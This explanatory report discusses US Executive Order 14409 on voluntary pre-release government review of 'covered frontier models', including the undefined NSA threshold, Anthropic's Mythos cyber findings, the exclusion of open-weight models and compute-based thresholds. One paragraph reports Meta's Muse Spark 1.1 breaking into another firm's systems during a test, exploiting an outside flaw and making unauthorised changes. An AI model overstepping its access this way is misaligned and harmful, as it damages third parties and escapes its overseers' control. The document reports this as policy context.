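# Which AI models the US government asks to see before release, and why the threshold was left open

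## What the United States asks AI developers to share before release

Under Executive Order 14409, AI developers may voluntarily give the US federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before outside partners receive them. President Donald Trump signed the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it three days later. The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides the threshold, which is the point on some measure at which a model enters the covered category.

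### Frontier models and how they reach the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article critical of the administration, calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". Older models fall further behind the frontier with each stronger release, even though they haven't changed. The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones.

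Developers make such a model in stages. They first train it on very large amounts of text and other data, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In post-training, they refine it for particular kinds of work, such as programming. Developers increasingly concentrate on this later stage to make models more capable, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. A model can therefore become considerably more capable between the end of its initial training and the day it goes on sale.

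Arguments over thresholds often refer to two measures of a model, its training compute and its benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Specialists write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26 operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. CyberGym, for example, is a benchmark for computer security. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but needs a working model to get a benchmark score.

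Release can also happen in steps. OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request. Twelve days later, the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Developers also add safeguards along the way, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of combining protections in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

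Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the model once copies are in circulation. A closed model is available only through its developer or licensed hosts, who can still change its safeguards or cut off a customer after release. The government's framework nevertheless covers only closed models, according to anonymous sources in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), which reports on the August meetings where officials presented the framework.

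### Why a government would want access first

The practical argument for early access is that people are slow to repair software. Someone has to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction (a patch), and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Security teams often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require taking a system offline, as Axios explained in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most cyberattacks use publicly known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

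If a model that is good at finding software flaws goes on general sale without warning, attackers and defenders start using it on the same day, and the defenders' work takes longer. A month's head start lets software makers run the model on their own code while officials warn the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids about what is coming. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, adds in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that early access gives agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it. It also cautions that a government store of sensitive model details and threat data could itself become a target.

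### The testing agreements with CAISI

Before the order, the US government could already get this kind of access through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it.

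Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums of understanding with no legal force.

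Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and testing can move to classified settings. The 2024 agreements continue on renegotiated terms. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had previously prioritized rapid innovation.

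The Congressional Research Service notes that the two 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Gizmodo, relaying a newspaper report, described a June 2026 White House directive that curbed CAISI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's developers had not known about. Anthropic attributed these discoveries to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that makes a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

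The company described three of the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

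Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders could check only part of the account. The maintainers had patched the three example flaws, so outsiders could inspect those details. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the rest. These digital fingerprints will let others confirm later what the company knew in April. Anthropic had little choice about withholding the details, since its security team said over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

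Anthropic limited access to Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 fixes in its April release with the model's help, more than 20 times its monthly average. Tests that Axios reported in June suggest why installing patches matters as much as writing them. Given 18 Firefox security patches, Mythos built working attacks on 8 of the flaws they corrected. It also produced 8 attacks from a set of 21 Windows kernel flaws, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. At that speed, an operator who waits a week to install a patch is exposed for most of the week.

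Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials when it made the announcement. Two sources told Axios, for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings in late April with technology companies and trade groups about the concerns raised by Mythos and similar models. Trump called off a planned signing in May, and the order followed on 2 June. It refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI and doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, but outside observers agree that Mythos and the order are linked. The Center for American Progress wrote that Mythos triggered the order, and Breaking Defense, in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), presented Mythos as the most famous example of the threat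 behind it.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 contains the procedure for sharing models. Trump assigned the work to the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. CAISI does not appear in the text.

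The departments had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, which the NSA's director would use to determine the threshold, and a voluntary framework through which developers could deal with the government. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration had still not published the framework when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. The procedure described below therefore comes from the order, and the framework may have added details that are not public.

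Under Section 3(b)(i), a developer can begin by asking the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. The wording allows the developer to ask well before the model is finished.

If the answer is yes, under Section 3(b)(ii) the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive a covered model after the government but before general release. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on what officials may use or disclose. According to Axios' sources, the framework would have the models kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them. The sources also said officials encouraged companies to send versions close to the ones they plan to release.

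The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public usually waits longer. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and general release would come some time after 1 October, once the partners had done their work. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the practical delay before a model reaches the open market can exceed the review window. Mythos went to partners in April, and a public version with extra guardrails followed about two months later, in June.

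Under Section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. This follows the arrangement Anthropic set up for Mythos, but gives officials a part in choosing the partners. Section 2(d) of the order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so that partners' findings can reach the people who have to install the fixes.

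Finally, Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's fact sheet for the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the clause as part of a balance between innovation and national security. Legal commentators at Just Security argued that the clause gives up a power the president did not have. In their view, an executive order could have imposed licensing only if the president relied on an existing statute, which this order does not do, or Congress passed a new one.

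Companies have responded, though the public does not know how many. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

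### What depends on the threshold

The CAISI agreements did not need a threshold because they work like contracts with named companies. Anthropic and NIST can settle between themselves what counts as a major new model. The order is open to any developer, including ones that have never dealt with the government, so it needs a category to determine which models are included. All three options in Section 3(b) concern covered frontier models, so a developer whose model falls outside the category has nothing to offer under the framework and no partners to choose, however capable the model may be. Section 2(c) also uses the category when it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

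If the NSA sets the threshold too low, officials spend up to a month reviewing models that pose no serious national-security risk while the developers wait. If it sets the threshold too high, models that do pose such a risk are released without review. The Congressional Research Service lists narrow criteria as one possible cause of gaps in coverage, along with developers who decline to take part and reviews too short to find the danger.

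Developers that stay out of the programme can still have their models classified as covered. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label", wrote Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The order also gives developers no way to challenge the label, since Section 5(c) states that it creates no right enforceable in court. To plan their releases, developers need to know early whether a model is covered. A company that finds out in the last week before a partner release must either postpone the release or give the government less than the 30 days. Axios found companies asking in August whether models they were still building would be covered.

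## What a "covered frontier model" is, and three ways its threshold is undetermined

The public cannot tell where the threshold for a covered frontier model lies, for three reasons. President Trump's order contains no threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the NSA. The director decides in a classified process, so outsiders don't know whether a threshold exists yet. The framework that officials showed to companies in August reportedly describes covered models in terms it doesn't define. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. The NSA could set a numerical threshold and keep it secret, and companies could still argue over what "state-of-the-art" means even if the White House published the framework.

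### What Section 3(a) leaves to the NSA

Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, directs the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director chooses the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

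The order doesn't define the term any further. It sets no training compute threshold or benchmark score, lists no companies or dangerous tasks, and gives the director no criteria for choosing among these measures.

The wording mentions only cyber capability. The verb "maintain" suggests that officials will keep revising the tests as models improve, so a threshold based on those tests would have to change too. The phrase "AI models" is not restricted to American, closed or general-purpose models. If later accounts of the framework include such limits, officials added them after Trump signed.

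The order is less clear about who applies the threshold once the director has chosen it. Under Section 3(b)(i), a developer asks "the Federal Government" whether its model is covered, but the order does not name the office that answers. In August, Axios' sources said the reviews would involve various administration officials rather than a single agency. If coverage questions are handled the same way, officials who read the test results differently could give a developer different answers about the same model.

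### Whether a threshold exists

On 3 August, Axios quoted a White House official who called the framework complete. In the quoted statement, the official did not mention the threshold or the benchmarking process, which was due at the same time as the framework, so the statement is no evidence that the director had chosen a threshold.

Axios reported that the threshold itself is classified. The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, and it allows officials to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the NSA would find it hard to publish a threshold defined by secret tests, so the threshold will probably be secret in practice.

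An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the director has fixed a score that a model has to reach, is judging each model individually, or has not decided. The difference matters to a developer planning a release, because it can test its own model against a fixed score if officials share the tests, but can only ask about a case-by-case judgement.

Some critics of the secrecy accept part of it. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). In a letter to Trump dated 9 September, 28 organisations grant that officials may have to withhold some portions of the framework for national security, but ask them to disclose its standards, requirements, structure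 and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation.

### The framework that companies saw on 4 August

Trump ordered officials neither to classify the framework nor to publish it. The White House official who spoke to Axios said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, three sources confirmed to Axios that the White House had no plan to release it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

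On that day, 4 August, officials went over the framework with company staff at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among the companies present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended, and cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Other companies would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that morning that the secrecy would complicate that choice.

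The public knows the definition from people who attended or heard about these meetings and spoke anonymously. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The Wall Street Journal's sources limited the category further, to closed American models that show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking on performance benchmarks (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Three people described the policy to POLITICO as a way of vetting the cybersecurity risks of top-tier American products (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

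All three accounts include closed models near the top of the market in the category. They differ on whether a model must be outstanding at hacking in particular, which only the text would settle. Axios' sources may have shortened a longer definition, or the Journal's sources may have added the cyber element from the order.

Axios' sources also said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Mitchell reported that some people in the industry complained of little guidance, while others thought the framework was loose because officials meant to change it as the technology developed. All of this reporting goes back to one day of meetings, and the reporters may have spoken to some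 of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the number of outlets suggests.

WIRED reported on 12 August that other parts of the administration were pressing the White House for a fuller arrangement with the leading developers because the framework was too vague. This account is second-hand, from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), which relayed the WIRED report in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026).

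The August text may also not have been final. The White House called it complete, but Forlini said the companies were reviewing a current draft and that people at the meeting had raised the idea of a further event. WIRED's sources thought officials would almost certainly revise the text.

In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers among the open questions. Between then and early December, it appears that nobody published or leaked the text or announced an amendment. Mitchell reported that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a Freedom of Information Act request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". If he succeeds, the public would get the framework's wording but not any classified threshold.

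The government has changed the offices around the framework more than the framework itself, without giving developers a published definition of a covered frontier model. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had set up a "super intelligence" task force by early October, and that it had to reconcile divided factions in his Cabinet. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was informally reporting to a White House office.

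### Applying the definition to hard cases

GPT-5.6 or Mythos would be covered under any reading of the reported terms. But those terms are hard to apply to models that are slightly less capable or have different strengths.

Suppose the strongest closed model completes 90 of 100 hacking tasks and a rival's model completes 82. If "state-of-the-art" means the best available, the rival's model is not covered, and its developer can release it without offering it to the government first. If it means close to the best, the model is covered, and someone has to decide whether a gap of eight tasks is close. Ramkumar's sources evidently had the looser meaning in mind, since they expected the framework to apply to all of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and thought that SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it.

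That distinction matters for models such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which did real damage but which the Journal's sources did not consider clearly among those the framework was written for. In the same week as the White House meetings, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into another firm's systems during a security test. A contractor's misconfiguration had given the model internet access, and it then found and exploited a flaw in an outside service and made unauthorised changes, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarised. This was one break-in at an unnamed company, far smaller in scale than the thousands of flaws that Anthropic attributed to Mythos.

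If a developer reaches in December the level that Mythos had in April, its model may be well behind the leaders and so no longer state-of-the-art. It could still do what alarmed officials in the spring, apart from exploiting flaws that people have since patched. A threshold that ranks models against each other would miss this model, while one set at a fixed level of ability would catch it. WIRED's article hints that at least one official thinks in fixed terms. In 凤凰网's account, he compared other models with "Mythos-class" models and GPT-5.6, which is the closest anyone in the administration has come to giving a public reference point.

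It is unclear whether the framework covers a small model trained specifically for hacking, which might beat every general-purpose model at finding software flaws but be mediocre at everything else. Such a model could qualify under Section 3(a), which tests for cyber capability regardless of size or breadth, and under the Journal's version of the framework. It might not qualify under Axios' version, if "state-of-the-art capabilities" means capabilities in general, and it would not be a "frontier model" in the ordinary sense, because it isn't general-purpose. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release, as Forlini reported. But Google did so before the framework was finished, so its decision is evidence of the company's caution and not of what the framework covers.

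The order and the reported framework seem to conflict over whether a model that is weak at hacking but strong in biology is covered. Help with designing a pathogen is a national-security risk on any normal understanding, so the model would meet one part of the definition that Axios' sources gave. The Center for American Progress also lists biological attacks beside cyberattacks among the dangers of frontier models. But the classified benchmarking process measures only cyber capability, so it would not give the NSA a score that reflected the biological danger. The most natural reading of Section 3(a) excludes the model, though its developer could still take it to CAISI under a testing agreement. This case would be unusual for the largest developers, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, but a company that builds models only for biological research could easily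 produce such a model.

Developers update their models every few months, but neither the order nor the press accounts of the framework address new versions. If each update to a covered model counts as a new covered model, a company that releases an update every month and offers the full 30 days each time would always have a version under review. If no update counts, a company could show the government a modest version and then strengthen it through post-training. A rule might count only updates that make the model substantially more capable, but officials would then need a way to measure the increase, and the developer would need the result before setting a release date.

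A system can become more dangerous without any change to the model's parameters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), written before Trump signed the order, pointed out that a frontier system's capabilities come from the model, the computing power available to it and its scaffolding together. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. Better scaffolding could push a model over a hacking threshold it had previously failed to reach. The organisation concluded that the government should decide which developers to review, not which individual models. Section 3(a) instead attaches the designation to "an AI model".

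A new model might also be no better than one already on sale. An official who asks how much extra risk its release creates could reasonably decide not to review it, because it adds little to what attackers can do if they can already buy its equal. The Center for American Progress, however, defines a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed" today's most advanced models, which would include an equal. The official in WIRED's report also spoke of covering open-weight models once they equal Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 on general sale. Reviewing an equal could be sensible because the new developer may have weaker safeguards or may sell to customers whom the first one refused.

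In all these cases the developer at least intends to release something. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so the procedure does not obviously apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

Officials set one clear limit in August by leaving open-weight models out of the framework, according to every account of the meetings. Axios' sources added that the framework's text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models already released. Nothing in the order's wording supports the exclusion. If an open-weight model passed the threshold set by the NSA's director, the framework would still give its developer no procedure to follow.

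Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether the exclusion still allowed them to submit a model if they wanted to. Before release, an open-weight model's parameters are on the developer's own computers, just as a closed model's are, so nothing technical prevents officials from testing it for 30 days in the same way. The review would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't undo the release.

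The best argument for leaving these models out is that they were not yet good enough to matter. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models lacked the advanced capabilities of the top American ones. Reviewing them would then have delayed their developers by up to a month for little gain in security. According to 凤凰网, some officials told WIRED that such long testing could hold back development. Another argument is that open-weight models increase competition by giving customers an alternative to a few large closed developers. Nolan reported the view that fewer regulatory obstacles would help companies trying to catch up. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than competition from Chinese models.

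Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the August meetings, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, had seen Trump and two Cabinet members the week before, according to Mitchell. This shows that Nvidia had access to officials, but none of the reporting establishes that it asked for the exclusion or that officials granted it to help the company.

If weak performance is the reason for excluding open-weight models, however, a separate exclusion is hard to explain, because a model that is not state-of-the-art already falls outside the category. The exclusion makes a difference only when an open-weight model becomes as capable as the leading closed ones, and weak performance is then no longer a reason to exclude it.

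Administration officials seem to have seen this. Mitchell reported that they told companies on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models. The official in WIRED's article expected the framework to include these models over the following months, once they matched Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua, likewise said that they might face review after a breakthrough in capability. By these accounts the exclusion is temporary, but officials do not appear to have announced an end to it.

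Critics mainly object that the exclusion exempts the models Washington is most worried about. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and Nolan pointed to releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that keep coming close to the American frontier. Both American companies and criminals can download them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

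Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the leading models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies take part because they want to be on good terms with the US government, and a Chinese developer has no such motive. Hoefer called restrictions on the use of Chinese models a separate fight over access and procurement. Axios listed measures the administration had considered for that purpose, including a licensing requirement through the Commerce Department's Entity List, conditions on American companies that host Chinese models, and an official advisory discouraging their use.

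Hoefer is right about the Chinese developers. Deleting the exclusion would not lead Moonshot to show the NSA a model a month before release, and the agency can download and test an open-weight model the day it appears. But his reply covers only developers who would refuse an invitation. Nvidia and other American companies that release open weights might well accept, and for them the exclusion determines whether the government sees a model before everyone else does.

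Those companies may not welcome being left out, either. Some in the industry told Nolan that customers could come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", and officials told WIRED they worried about the same double standard. Businesses might avoid an open-weight model without official testing even if it costs less. Others expect developers that avoid the month's delay to gain on those that wait. There is no evidence yet of how customers have reacted, because so little is known about which companies have submitted models.

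## Thresholds set by training compute or developer size

A numerical threshold would settle many of the disputes over what "state-of-the-art" means. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have chosen an amount of training compute. Neither Trump's order nor any press account of the August framework includes such a figure, but the rules elsewhere are the best guide to what the NSA would gain or lose by using one. Recent disclosures about how cheaply developers train strong models have strengthened the case for basing the threshold on the developer's size instead.

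### How to estimate training compute

Analysts usually start from a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For every token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how each parameter contributed to the error and how to adjust it, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

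Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations. With 34 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^26. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 covers only the second model, though users would probably struggle to tell the two apart.

Many recent models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only some of their parameters to process each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, so a model with two trillion parameters in total may count as if it had 200 billion.

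People who don't know a model's parameters or training data can estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, by the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and by the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $140 million.

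Neither calculation includes post-training unless the analyst adds it. California's law requires developers to add it, according to the law firm Orrick in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total must include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If the developer in the example ended its initial run at 9 × 10^25 operations and used another 1.1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning months later, its model would cross the threshold during that later training.

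### The figures in existing rules

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more compute than that, and on models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. Both figures were to apply until the department defined its own technical conditions. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for the number, but other lawmakers copied it.

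| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | California's wording | Law, amended March 2026 |
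| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | California's wording | Law |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | California's wording | Draft in the US House |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's SB 53 uses compute to define a frontier model and then sorts developers by revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report.

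New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*. The original version also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered models that a developer derived from a larger one. Legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording. The Center for Strategic and International Studies compared such rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that they are more alike in how they govern models than in which models they cover.

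The tenfold difference between the European and American figures has since become a political dispute in Washington. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In October 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*. On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

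Sacks's worry about small companies is somewhat justified, regardless of how much the leading companies spend. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But four days later, Anthropic published evidence that his figure of 10^27 is much too high for most of its models.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Compute can also be known early, and outsiders can verify it.

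Knowing a model's training compute early would matter a great deal under Trump's order, because an official could use the training plan to answer a developer's question about an unfinished model. California already counts planned compute. According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started a training run in which it intends to use enough computing power.

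Checking a model's training compute takes less work than testing the model for dangerous abilities. An official needs only the developer's records of chips, hours and data, not classified tests or expert hackers. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out most small firms and university laboratories, while a company that spends $140 million on one training run can usually afford a compliance officer.

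Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute to choose which models to evaluate, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs, because they do not think it measures danger well enough. Under this two-stage trigger, regulators would use compute, which is easy to measure, to pick out candidates, and then a more demanding test to decide among them. The advantages of using compute may be temporary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours using compute in regulation, concedes that progress in hardware and software will weaken many compute-based policies over time.

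### Efficiency gains and the objection to fixed figures

The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers fixed thresholds shortsighted and argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

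Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but disagree about whether it is good enough for choosing which models to test. Selecting some harmless models does little damage, because the tests will clear them, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. The threshold's value therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous models developers can build below it.

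That number should rise as training methods improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

More recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or doubles roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today requires about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute required falls below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

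The sixfold figure is an average over general abilities, so the compute needed for hacking skill may fall faster or more slowly. Some developers also lack the best methods, which the leading companies often keep secret. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. With the slower gains that Hernandez and Brown found, the requirement would still fall from 10^26 to about 3.5 × 10^25 in two years, well under the American threshold.

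Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the totals include post-training. If so, these models fall below California's threshold even when all the compute the law counts is included, and the state's definition of a frontier model excludes some models that Anthropic considers to have advanced the frontier.

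A threshold of 10^26 operations might still have covered Mythos, despite the disclosure. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He supposed that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. If these guesses are right, the American threshold may still cover the most dangerous models by a small margin, but another year of sixfold efficiency gains would eliminate that margin.

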